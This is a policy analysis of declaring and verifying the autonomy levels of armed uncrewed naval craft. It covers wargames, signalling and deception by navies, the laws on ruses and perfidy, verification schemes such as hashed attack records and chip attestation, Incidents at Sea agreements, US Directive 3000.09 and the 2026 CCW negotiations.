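RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa Peace Foundation's account, misunderstanding and a low threshold for attacking machines seem to have mattered at least as much. The American players didn't know what the AI's one-ship blockade meant. China may have thought that sinking an empty cargo ship and shooting down empty aircraft carried little risk, but the allies responded by killing a crew, which the players decided to do without being rushed into it by a fast-reacting machine.

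RAND also looked at whether people or machines made the decisions and which of them were in danger. The allies mostly let people decide and put machines in danger, which made escalation less likely and mistakes less damaging. China did the reverse, leaving many decisions to AI while people crewed its submarine. But the allies' more cautious arrangement left them reacting to Chinese moves, and China largely determined when the conflict escalated. A government that announces humans will decide on every shot may face the same problem if its adversary concludes that it can always move first.

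The game is weak evidence about the effect of announcing a level. China's lack of response to the autonomous missile defences could mean that the signal failed, that it worked, or that the Chinese players would have watched the exercise whatever the level of autonomy. To separate these explanations, RAND would have needed to run the same exercise with the defences under manual control. RAND calls the work exploratory. An outcome with a one-in-twenty chance can occur the first time someone plays, so we can learn little from one escalating game about how often such crises would escalate.

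*Wargames Can't Tell Us How to Deter a Chinese Attack on Taiwan* (Heath, 2023) raises a deeper problem with wargames about deterrence. It warns against using games designed to simulate combat to answer political questions, such as how to deter an attack or control escalation, because these require different information from questions about combat. Replacing the players with software to get more runs wouldn't solve this. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared 107 national-security experts with language models simulating the players in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed but differed significantly in the particular actions they chose, and those actions determine whether a crisis escalates.

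### The CNAS exercise

Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution ran the second game as part of Shugart's study for CNAS. It was set in 2030, during Chinese live-fire exercises in the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The United States sent a carrier group to support the Philippines, and both powers deployed large numbers of uncrewed craft. Founders Pledge, which helped to fund the project, reports that the organisers asked each group of participants to imagine the crisis with a different set of confidence-building measures already in place. The measures under discussion included a public declaration that armed autonomous systems would follow the "shoot-second" rule.

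This design allowed comparison, which the single RAND game did not. But a group's discussion depends heavily on who is in it, so a difference between two groups could come from the people as easily as from the measures. The participants, who included officials, officers and AI experts, met in Washington and could only guess how Beijing would interpret a declaration.

According to Breaking Defense, the participants shared Shugart's view that such rules are worth adopting even without China. But he writes that the rules might be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, because both sides might want to use uncrewed craft against each other on purpose. He calls this a "half-rung" on the ladder of escalation, because a government can destroy a drone to show that it is serious, and the other side can accept the loss without going to war.

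The RAND game seems to contradict this, since attacks on empty ships and aircraft led to the first deaths. The two can be reconciled because the half-rung holds only if the reply also hits a machine, and in the game the allies responded to the loss of uncrewed aircraft by sinking a crewed submarine. A boat that automatically fires back at a crewed warship would remove the half-rung, because it would turn a loss of equipment into a fight with casualties before any leader had chosen one. A government that values drones as a safe way to absorb an attack therefore has good reason not to give them automatic return fire, even though this makes them easier targets.

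### Secrecy and ambiguity

A navy might prefer not to announce anything. Leys argues that a perfectly predictable autonomous weapon is vulnerable to a more adaptable enemy. If an enemy knows that a boat will fire on any craft within 500 metres, he can attack from 600. If he knows that it always fires back, he can send cheap decoys to use up its missiles. Eight decoys at $20,000 each would cost him $160,000, while eight missiles might cost the navy $8 million.

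An enemy could also bait the boat. He might shoot at it from behind a crowded ferry, with a camera running, and hope that its return fire hits the ferry. Using civilians this way would be illegal, but the pictures would show the other side's machine killing them. A third party that wanted a war between two navies could also fire the first shot to draw the boat's fire.

Keeping a rule secret protects it only until somebody tests it, and CNAS notes that an adversary may provoke an uncrewed system to learn how it is programmed. Suppose the adversary knows only that a boat opens fire at some distance between zero and 2 km. He could send a cheap drone to 1 km, then another to 1,500 metres if the boat fired or 500 metres if it did not, and keep halving the remaining range. Five tests would narrow the range of possible distances to about 60 metres. A well-equipped navy could learn the rule by sacrificing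 a few drones, while fishermen would still not know it. The owner could change the rule from time to time, but that might confuse its own crews.

Ambiguity is a middle course, in which a government reveals that its boats may fire automatically but not which ones or when. An adversary then has to allow for automatic fire, and the government can still back down without breaking a promise. Similarly, US policy is not to discuss whether a particular ship, submarine or aircraft is carrying nuclear weapons.

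An adversary that has to plan for the worst may act as if it were true. If one boat in ten can fire automatically and nobody can tell which, a frightened captain on the other side may treat all ten as if they could. Laird argues that a state facing weapons that decide at machine speed may feel pressure to strike first, because it fears having to fight back with whatever survives. CNAS makes a related point about naval warfare, in which the side that lands the first effective missile attack is likely to win. Even mistaken beliefs can cause escalation. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the concern that AI could change how states perceive the balance of power, and that such perceptions could lead to unintended escalation.

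A government can disclose more about its reassurances than about its threats. It could promise that its boats never fire first and publish the distance others should keep, but not reveal how or when the boats fire back. The published information helps a rival avoid an accidental clash. Keeping the rules for firing back secret makes the boats harder to bait and lets leaders decide how to respond.

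Promising to fire second lets an enemy take the first shot in safety. That risk is usually acceptable for an uncrewed boat worth a few million dollars but not for a carrier with about 5,000 people on board, so the promise shouldn't cover the weapons that protect the carrier from missiles. An adversary may distrust even a declaration meant purely to reassure it. Shugart acknowledges that China might become more suspicious if the United States announced new rules by itself.

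### When a mark carries information

Whatever a government announces, an adversary has to work out how much it tells him about the boat in front of him. Suppose a navy has 1,000 boats, of which 300 can fire autonomously, and paints a red stripe on its boats to show this. If 90% of the autonomous boats carry the stripe, that makes 270. If 60% of the other 700 boats also carry it, whether by mistake or to scare people off, that makes another 420. A captain who sees a stripe is then looking at one of 690 boats, of which 270 are autonomous:

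270 ÷ (270 + 420) = 39%

Before he saw the stripe, his best estimate was 30%, so he has learned very little. If only 5% of the other boats carried the stripe, there would be 35 of them, and the figure would be:

270 ÷ (270 + 35) = 89%

The autonomous boats carry the stripe equally often in both cases. The stripe is informative when it is rare on the remotely piloted boats. A navy that wants others to believe its marks should therefore worry more about stripes on remotely piloted boats than about autonomous boats without them.

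A missing stripe can be more informative than a stripe. In the first case, 310 boats have no stripe and only 30 of them are autonomous, so a captain who sees a plain hull can lower his estimate from 30% to about 10%. About one plain boat in ten could still fire at him without a human decision, so he would be wrong to feel safe.

Honest mistakes make the stripe less reliable, just as lies do. If crews switch boats from autonomous to remote operation but leave the stripe on, and 20% of the other 700 boats carry an outdated stripe as a result, only 66% of striped boats (270 of 410) are autonomous. A mark that shows what a boat can do would stay accurate longer than one that shows its current mode.

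### When lying pays

A stripe costs almost nothing to paint, and a remotely piloted boat may be safer if it looks as if it will fire back automatically. Suppose false stripes save a navy one $5 million boat a year, and others have a 10% chance of discovering the deception in any year. Lying then pays unless discovery would cost the navy more than $50 million (5 ÷ 0.1). An adversary who can estimate these numbers will believe the stripe only if he thinks discovery would cost the navy more than that.

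If a navy is caught using a false mark, the main harm to it is that others stop believing its true ones. A navy with 300 autonomous boats that rely on the stripe has much more to lose than a navy with three. The harm would also be greater in a long peace, when both sides expect to meet again the next day, than on the eve of a war. Marks are therefore likely to be least believable just before a war, when a captain most needs them.

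A government may also lie by describing an autonomous boat as remotely piloted, either to avoid criticism or to let the boat get closer to an enemy. So an adversary has reason to doubt both a claim that a boat is autonomous and a claim that it is remotely piloted. Whether the adversary can check either claim depends on what inspectors or sensors can detect.

A government can make a claim more credible by accepting a disadvantage that a liar would avoid. For example, it could send its boats to sea without any equipment for receiving orders. It then couldn't recall them, which a navy with remotely piloted boats would never accept. This would be reckless, but it would convincingly show that nobody can stop the boats from firing back.

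### Is a false marking legal?

International humanitarian law (IHL) allows a good deal of deception in armed conflict. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, permits ruses of war such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation, as long as they don't break another rule of IHL. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy, which means leading him to believe that IHL entitles him to protection, or obliges him to protect someone else, with the intent to betray his trust.

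A false statement about a boat's autonomy level is probably a lawful ruse, because it doesn't exploit the enemy's respect for the law. If a navy paints "remotely piloted" on a boat that chooses its own targets, an enemy warship may misjudge how fast the boat will react. But the warship may lawfully attack a military boat at either level, and neither level gives the warship legal protection from the boat. Painting "autonomous" on a remotely piloted boat to scare off attackers is much like putting a wooden gun on a fort.

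It would be different if the same boat carried a red cross or posed as a civilian research vessel until it was close enough to attack. The enemy would have held fire because the law required it, and if people died as a result, that would be perfidy. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by experts, also lists attacking while pretending to surrender or to be in distress as perfidy.

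This creates a problem for the proposed sign that an uncrewed craft is out of control. Suppose an armed boat falsely displays two red lights, the usual signal for a ship that can't manoeuvre, and fires on a warship that comes to look. A lawyer could defend the trick as a ruse, because the signal means that other vessels should keep clear, not that the ship needs rescuing. The defence would be much harder if the boat also sent a distress call. A false "weapon locked" message is harder to classify. It might be an ordinary lie about equipment, but if the enemy reasonably took it as an offer to surrender, an attack would look perfidious. States could remove the doubt by agreeing that nobody may attack while displaying either sign.

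A ruse that is lawful against an enemy can still endanger civilians. A civilian skipper may stop 600 metres from an armed boat because its sign gives 500 metres as its firing limit. If the boat actually fires at targets up to 1 km away, the false sign has put him in danger, and a commander who must take precautions to spare civilians would struggle to justify it. The concepts of perfidy and ruses apply to armed conflict. In peacetime, false lights can break the international collision rules, and a false declaration can break an agreement the government has signed.

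## Can outsiders check the declared level?

An adversary who suspects that a navy paints false stripes on its boats could ask to send inspectors aboard. The inspectors would find a gun, cameras, a radio and a computer, but a boat that waits for a pilot's command can carry the same equipment as one that chooses its own targets, because the difference is mostly in the software. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) warned that if a weapon can already find and track targets by itself, making it fully autonomous "could be as simple as throwing a (software) switch".

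Inspectors could in principle read the code, but few navies would let them, because the code would show a rival how the boat recognises targets and how to fool it. Even if a navy agreed, it could load a different version minutes after the inspectors left, as Altmann (2024) points out in *Verification Is Possible*. He concludes that nobody can realistically confirm in advance that an uncrewed weapon is unable to attack autonomously.

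Shugart's 2024 study for CNAS sorts what outsiders might want to know about an uncrewed craft roughly as follows:

| Outsiders can readily check | Outsiders can't readily check |
|---|---|
| Whether some craft are armed, and with what | Whether a craft is under remote control or acting autonomously |
| Position, speed and altitude | Its programmed rules for using force in an emergency |
| Routine behaviour around other craft | How a government will react if it loses the craft |
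| Markings and lights | Who owns the craft, and whether a contractor operates it |
| Voice and digital broadcasts | How many craft are in an area, and whether any carry nuclear weapons |

Outsiders can check only some of what a boat broadcasts. Radar can confirm that the boat is where its AIS signal places it, but can't confirm a broadcast that it is remotely piloted.

### Rules about conduct

Rivals can avoid having to check a declared level of autonomy by agreeing on how their craft behave rather than on their software. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules of behavior for crewed ships and aircraft in the Incidents at Sea Agreement of May 1972. In the 1960s their ships had bumped each other and their aircraft had made threatening passes. In 1968 a Soviet bomber flying repeatedly past the carrier USS Essex crashed, and the bomber's crew died.

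*The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (Pedrozo, 2012) lists what the agreement required. Ships had to keep well clear of each other, and a ship watching another had to stay far enough away to avoid a collision. Neither side could hinder a formation or a carrier launching aircraft, make mock attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or shine lights on their bridges. Each side also had to warn mariners and pilots before doing anything dangerous on the high seas. A captain could tell whether the other side was obeying these rules without knowing its orders.

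Pedrozo reports that within two years incidents fell from 100 a year to 40. During the Arab-Israeli war of October 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships operated in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. The agreement may not be the only cause, because relations were already improving, and the two governments signed their first treaties limiting nuclear arms at the same summit.

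Events after relations worsened are better evidence. In April 1980, months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States counted six Soviet violations in eight days around the USS Harlan County, a landing ship observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Winkler (2022) describes the response in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*. Navy officials protested to the Soviet naval attaché, and after two more incidents the head of the US Navy considered postponing the annual review of the agreement. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the review was the place to seek redress, so the Americans went to Moscow and raised the incidents there.

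The protests seem to have had some effect. In 1983 the Soviet navy interfered with the recovery operation after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. The United States protested under the agreement and the harassment stopped, according to an American admiral quoted in the Naval Historical Foundation's *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016). The U.S. Naval Institute reports that a US diplomat who attended two reviews in the mid-1980s recalled a Soviet admiral admitting that a pilot had broken the rules and promising to punish him. After Soviet complaints, the Americans also changed how their aircraft approached Soviet bombers. These accounts all come from American sources.

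The agreement didn't stop deliberate confrontation. In February 1988 Soviet warships rammed two American ships in the Black Sea. CNAS counts this as a violation, although the agreement covered the high seas and the ramming happened in waters the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea. The historian Yuan Zhang argues that the agreement changed the form of the confrontation but did not ease the tension behind it. That is fair, but having fewer collisions was still a benefit.

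In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" on the same model, also for CNAS. It would set rules for how autonomous craft behave near other forces, have states share information about deployments in disputed areas, and let militaries consult when something goes wrong, perhaps over a hotline. Other navies could see whether a boat kept its distance without access to its code, and a rival would learn little beyond what its radar already showed.

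Suppose a rival has watched a navy's boats in 300 close encounters and seen no violation. If the boats broke the rules 1% of the time, the chance of seeing no violations in 300 encounters would be about 5% (0.99³⁰⁰), so the true rate is probably lower. But this estimate applies only to peacetime encounters with the software the boats were running at the time. A state planning a surprise attack could obey the rules until just before attacking, then load a different version.

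Conduct rules are therefore most useful between governments that both want to avoid an accident. Even then, a government may abandon a rule if obeying it becomes too great a disadvantage. Before the First World War, for example, warships were supposed to stop merchant ships and provide for their crews' safety before sinking them. Submarines couldn't do this without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack, and Germany eventually abandoned the rule.

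Agreements can also leave out some of the operators involved. Pedrozo notes that Chinese civilian agencies, cargo ships and fishing boats carried out most of the harassment of American ships between 2005 and 2009, and a navy-to-navy agreement wouldn't have covered them. A government could avoid such an agreement in the same way by having its coast guard or a contractor operate its drones. Autonomy would also complicate protests. A Soviet admiral could promise to punish a pilot, but the owner of a drone boat can only blame the software and promise to fix it. The other side can't inspect the fix, though it can watch whether the behaviour stops.

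### Sealed records of each attack

Gubrud and Altmann propose checking attacks afterwards. Under their treaty, a person would have to order every attack by a remotely operated weapon, with a narrow exception for systems like the Phalanx. An international organisation would examine the evidence, in five steps:

1. The control station records what the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and the identities of the operator and commander. The weapon keeps its own record of the shot.
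2. A device at the station computes a hash of its record, a short code that would come out differently if anyone changed a single bit of the record. It stores the hash with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call the device a "glass box" because its design is public.
3. The station sends the hash and the time to a second glass box on the weapon. This shows that the two were in contact, and the command must have an earlier time than the shot.
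4. Inspectors regularly collect the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
5. Months later, the organisation asks for the records of particular attacks, chosen at random or because something looked suspicious. It computes the hashes again and compares them with the ones it holds.

A rival who stole the hashes would learn nothing useful, because nobody can reconstruct a record from its hash. The records themselves would reveal how good the cameras are and how crews choose targets, so Altmann would delay their release until they no longer affect the fighting.

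Suppose a state carries out 1,000 attacks, 20 of them without a human decision, and the organisation examines 50 at random. The chance that it picks at least one of the 20 is nearly two in three. It must then recognise that attack as autonomous. A matching hash proves that nobody has altered the record since the device sealed it, but the record may have been misleading from the start. For example, if an operator presses a button whenever the software picks a target, the record will show a human command before every shot.

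A state could also hide weapons that have no glass boxes, or remove the boxes when a war begins. Gubrud and Altmann reply that powerful autonomous weapons need extensive testing, which would be hard to conceal. Their argument is more convincing for a large swarm than for a patrol boat that needs only a software update.

Altmann adds two signs of cheating that outsiders could notice during the fighting. A weapon might react faster than a person could, or a swarm might split into more groups than its operators could plausibly control. Cheaters could program a delay of several seconds before each shot, but they would then lose much of the speed that made autonomy attractive.

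The scheme is only a proposal. Militaries already record remote attacks, and software for computing hashes is in everyday use, but Altmann wrote in 2024 that the glass boxes still needed development and testing. He also called for a systematic study of how states might cheat.

Wreckage provides evidence without the owner's consent. *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* (Kallenborn, 2025) argues that a drone with no means of receiving commands very probably operated autonomously, and that one without a specialised AI chip probably could not have done so. The second inference is weaker, because the Harpy drone could find and attack radars on its own long before such chips existed. Ukrainian investigators have used recovered hardware and software in the Zaporizhzhia case. But a military drone may encrypt its data or destroy itself, and even if an intact drone's software could choose targets, a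 human may have been in control during the flight.

### Proof of which software is running

Through a technique called remote attestation, some computer chips can prove to an outsider which program they have started. The chip computes a hash of the program and signs it with a secret key from the manufacturer. The outsider checks the signature and compares the hash with that of an approved version. A navy could use this to show that the software on its boats requires a human command to fire, without handing over the code at each check.

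The proof depends on trusting the chip's manufacturer, as *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains for a civilian use. China and the United States would hardly trust proofs from each other's chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest passing everything through two security processors, one from each side, and locking the device if their outputs differ. An attacker may still be able to extract secrets by measuring a chip's power use or timing, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses.

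Someone also has to establish what the approved program does. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) says that methods for examining the inside of a neural network can't yet provide evidence that all experts would accept. A designer could reduce this problem by putting the rule "no shot without a human command" in a short, separate program that inspectors could read in full, while keeping the target-recognition software secret.

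An owner could cheat by wiring a second computer to the gun while the approved one keeps producing valid proofs. Aarne and Petrie warn that an owner could also replace the chip when war breaks out. The owner could stop providing proofs altogether, though this would alert the other side. Aarne and Petrie call the use of such chips in weapons speculative, and they leave open how a state could prove one fact about a drone without revealing others.

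Intel, AMD and Nvidia already sell chips that can do attestation. Nvidia's version doesn't yet work for jobs spread over several of its AI chips, which is a serious limitation for a data centre but probably not for a boat with only one chip. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds that outsiders could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort, but expects "severe political challenges" for detailed rules on mobile devices such as weapons.

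Another technique produces a mathematical proof that a particular output came from a particular AI model, without revealing the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a test in which the proof for a single output took 803 seconds (over 13 minutes). The language model in that test was probably far larger than anything a patrol boat needs to recognise a ship, and the boat could supply its proof after firing. But the proof would show only which model produced the output, not whether a person then approved the shot.

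### Physical limits and separate craft

Inspectors have more success with physical differences. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, they had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors told the two missiles apart by measuring neutrons, because they carried different warheads. The inspectors didn't need to open the missiles or learn how the warheads worked.

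An autonomy level produces no signature that outsiders can detect, so a designer would have to build in a physical limit for them to check. A patrol boat's gun could have a magazine that holds only 20 rounds, or a steel stop that prevents it from turning beyond a certain angle. A software update couldn't remove either one. These limits wouldn't show who decides to fire, but they would limit the damage if the declaration were false. The owner could still fit a bigger magazine, though this would take a workshop and some time. A rival that knew the magazine's size could also work out how many decoys it needs to empty the gun.

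A firing key like the one on an Aegis ship would better guarantee a human role, but an uncrewed boat has nobody aboard to turn it. A radio-controlled lock could replace the key, but inspectors would then have to determine whether a person or a computer was sending the signal.

Horowitz and Scharre's other suggestion, keeping separate craft for separate levels of autonomy, has the same weakness if the craft differ only in shape. A navy could load autonomous software onto the type it had declared to be remotely piloted. It could make the distinction checkable by building that type without the sensors or computing power needed to find targets. Inspectors could then look for forbidden parts, but small computers are easy to hide and quick to install.

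A ban on all armed uncrewed craft would be the easiest rule to check, because inspectors would only have to look for guns, bomb bays and attachment points for weapons on vehicles with no room for a crew. Altmann thinks this would be the best solution but that it comes too late, since around 40 countries own armed drones and won't give them up soon. Even under a ban, a workshop could arm a civilian drone after the inspectors had gone.

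### Will states accept inspections?

Governments have become less willing to let others check their weapons. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight. Governments reached 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

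An agreement can work without inspections. Gubrud and Altmann point to the bans on expanding bullets and blinding lasers, which states regularly respect although nobody verifies compliance. But those weapons are much less useful to an army than autonomy is, so states are less tempted to cheat.

The United States and China would also have to agree on whether trust or verification comes first. CNAS reports that China tends to treat mutual trust as a condition for verification, while Western governments usually hope that verification will create trust. China also tends to think that inspections favour the stronger side. Rules about conduct avoid much of this dispute, because a navy doesn't need permission to watch another country's boats in international waters.

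## What do present laws and policies require?

No treaty in force at the end of 2026 sets a maximum autonomy level for weapons or requires a government to disclose one. The more general rules of international humanitarian law (IHL) bind both sides in an armed conflict, whatever weapons they use. A national policy, such as the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, binds only that country's forces, and its government can rewrite it. Two international texts deal with autonomy directly but have no legal force. They are a political declaration from 2023 and a set of "elements" that states agreed in September 2026 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW).

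### Setting and limiting the level

Directive 3000.09 requires tests to show that a weapon completes its engagements within a time frame and area that match what its commander and operators intended. If it can't, it must break off the engagement or get further input from an operator. A loitering munition that can no longer determine its position and has lost its radio link must therefore stop. The directive sets no maximum level of autonomy and no standard size for a search area, so the commander could choose a small field or a whole district.

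Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. Before development formally starts, three officials must approve the weapon: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A similar group must approve it again before troops receive it.

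The Pentagon exempts some weapons from this review based on their intended use, including guns like the Phalanx that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or mass attacks. An operator must supervise these guns, and they must fire at objects such as missiles, not at people. Jammers and other non-lethal systems aimed at equipment are also exempt, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when there is an urgent military need. The Pentagon's 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for officials and a new working group, but Breaking Defense found no major new limits in it.

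Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising in real time or by setting the system's operating parameters beforehand. A commander could in principle satisfy the policy by restricting the weapon to a small search area, even without a radio link to it.

In a 2022 paper for the CCW talks, China proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them narrowly. A weapon must have all five of these features: it is lethal, works without any human intervention from start to finish, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and evolves beyond what people expect. Few militaries would want such a weapon, and one that could be switched off would fall outside the definition.

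The CCW elements began as the *Rolling text* (2025), a draft that negotiators in the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) revised from session to session. In the version of 18 December 2025, states should limit the "types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements" that a weapon can undertake by itself, so that the people responsible can anticipate and control its effects. These are four of the seven conditions on the drone that hunted rocket launchers.

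The draft uses "should" for the limits, but it flatly prohibits using a weapon if people can't anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires. A commander who sets no time limit would not break a rule by that alone, but might violate the prohibition if the weapon could then search for so long that nobody could foresee what it would hit.

More than 50 states have endorsed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. They pledge to give each military AI system an explicit, well-defined use, to test it for that use, and to have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications such as weapons. The declaration does not commit them to limiting the areas, times or numbers of attacks.

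### Changing the level in use

Directive 3000.09 requires that trained operators can readily understand a weapon's controls, get clear feedback on its status, and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These rules address part of what went wrong with the Patriot battery at Karbala, but the directive doesn't require a display to show what the operator's next action will do.

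The directive also requires that if an uncrewed platform carrying a semi-autonomous weapon loses communications, the weapon must not select a target that an operator had not already chosen. A jammed American drone could finish its attack on a vehicle its operator had chosen but could not look for another. To allow that, the Pentagon would have to treat and approve the drone as an autonomous weapon.

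The directive does not specify the rank of the person who may raise the level of autonomy. People who authorise or operate these weapons must follow the rules of engagement, so a force has to specify the rank in those rules or in a captain's standing orders.

Under the December CCW text, states should ensure that a weapon's mission parameters "cannot significantly be modified by the system without human intervention", including through learning during the mission. It is less clear how this applies to adaptive autonomy. Suppose a drone normally waits for approval, but its program lets it fire without it once its link has been down for a minute. Its owner would argue that the drone has modified nothing, because a person wrote the rule before launch.

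According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey's delegate gave a similar reading on the last day of the talks, saying that the clause doesn't preclude autonomous functions within parameters that a human authorised earlier, including for self-protection and navigation. If other states read it the same way, the clause would rule out a weapon that taught itself to attack a new kind of vehicle, but not one that raised its own level of autonomy when a programmed condition was met.

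The December text also calls for weapons that people can deactivate in time "and/or" that destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves. Because of the "and/or", a loitering munition that nobody can recall would comply if it destroyed itself at the end of its search. The Political Declaration calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, which would be harder to achieve for a munition without a data link.

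Under two further clauses, states should provide operators with "understandable human-machine interfaces" and matching training, and should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. Presumably, a software update that added an automatic mode to a patrol boat would need such a review, but switching on a mode that lawyers had already examined would not.

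### The pending American revision

The Pentagon had until 3 September 2026 to update Directive 3000.09. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so the 2023 requirements are the ones to use until a new text appears. CSIS notes that the yearly reviews that follow are the directive's first fixed revision cycle. A weapon that takes five years to develop may therefore have to satisfy five versions of the directive.

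The likely direction of a revision is easier to guess than its content. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January order on "any lawful use" of AI models implied a reassessment of the department's earlier restraints. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment. His questions reflect critics' fears and are not evidence of what the Pentagon has proposed.

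### What happened to the CCW text

The experts' group had until September 2026 to agree on its elements by consensus, so any one of the convention's 128 parties could block them. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks, circulated a new draft on 3 September. According to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript, he had removed a paragraph on manufacturing and transferring unlawful weapons. Some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, and he thought "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

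More changes followed the next day. The group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, after the chair had proposed stopping the clock so that the session would still count as 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists what the final version left out and blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening it.

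| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Outcome in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A system that "can" identify, select and engage a target | Kept, as a system that "is capable of" this |
| Human judgment and control | Needed to comply with international law, especially IHL | Kept, but tied to IHL alone |
| Mission parameters | No significant change by the system without a human | Kept in reworded form |
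| Manufacture and transfer | States "shall refrain" if a weapon can't comply with IHL | Dropped |
| Design and development | Must take the rules into account | References dropped |
| Ethical considerations | Due regard for them | Dropped |
| Military targets only | States should restrict use to military objects | Dropped before the final session |
| Predictability and reliability | Not mentioned | Added in the July draft, then dropped |

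For a weapon with several modes, the loss of "design and development" matters most. A commander can set a time limit only if a designer has built in that option, and rules that cover use alone don't require the designer to do so. The loss of predictability and reliability matters less than it appears to, because a similar requirement remained. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting a week later, the chair said that the measures rest on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

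The ICRC had accepted the July draft as a sufficient basis for a treaty but wanted two additions. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed a ban on weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". It also proposed limiting other autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Unlike a tank, a civilian bus may be a lawful target while it carries soldiers in the morning but not when a weapon finds it carrying only civilians in the afternoon. The adopted elements contain neither addition.

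### The Review Conference

Everyone praised the September report, but for different reasons. Austria said the report fell well short of its expectations and wanted to turn it into a treaty at once. Russia welcomed it but saw no convincing case for new restrictions, and said each state should choose its own forms of human control. Turkey accepted the text on the understanding that it creates no new obligations, doesn't require constant human control, and should not become a step towards a binding treaty.

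Support for negotiations grew from 42 countries, which made a joint statement in September 2025, to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch counted 76, of which 70 are parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). That is 55% of the parties, enough to win a majority vote, but the parties decide by consensus.

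The Review Conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The legal news site Jurist reports that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing IHL already governs these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding protocol or were open to negotiating one. This is a looser criterion than the one used for the September figures.

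The parties instead told the experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and put off choosing between a binding protocol and a non-binding framework until the draft is finished. Switzerland, which presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Both reactions are reasonable, because drafting an instrument goes further than listing elements for one, but a state that opposes a treaty can help write the text for two years and still refuse to make it binding.

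States that want a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s. They could then agree on stronger rules without Russian or American consent. Neither country would be likely to join, though, and Russia has called discussion in other forums counterproductive.

### Is a weapon with an automatic mode autonomous?

A system may be defined as autonomous by what it can do or by how people use it. Patrol boats with an automatic mode that no crew has ever used would be autonomous under the first test but not the second. Delegates in Geneva argued over this distinction, according to United Nations transcripts. On 31 August, Ireland rejected the phrase "designed to" as a loophole. The next day, Germany, Japan, Norway and Canada supported a British proposal to cover components that "can" identify, select and engage a target. Israel preferred components that operate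 together "to" do so, which would tie the definition more closely to a system's function.

Before the final text went to adoption, the chair recorded that the words "is capable of" determine what the definition covers, regardless of the system's design purpose or primary function. The patrol boats would therefore fall within the definition.

Judging a system by the modes it has, rather than by the mode in use or its declared purpose, has practical advantages. A crew can change modes in a second, and the owner can declare any purpose. A rival can't see which mode is on, but may be able to learn from sales brochures or tests that an automatic mode exists. An automatic mode is also most likely to come on for the first time in an emergency, so lawyers and testers need to examine it beforehand, whatever the owner intends.

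Judging a system's autonomy by how it is used also has advantages. IHL applies to particular attacks, and an attack in which a sailor examines and approves the target differs from one in which software picks it. A capability test classifies both the same way. Its boundary is also uncertain, because a software update could enable almost any armed drone with a camera to choose targets. If the test counts what an update could add, nearly all such drones are autonomous. If it counts only what is already installed, a navy could avoid the label by keeping the automatic mode ashore and loading it just before a war.

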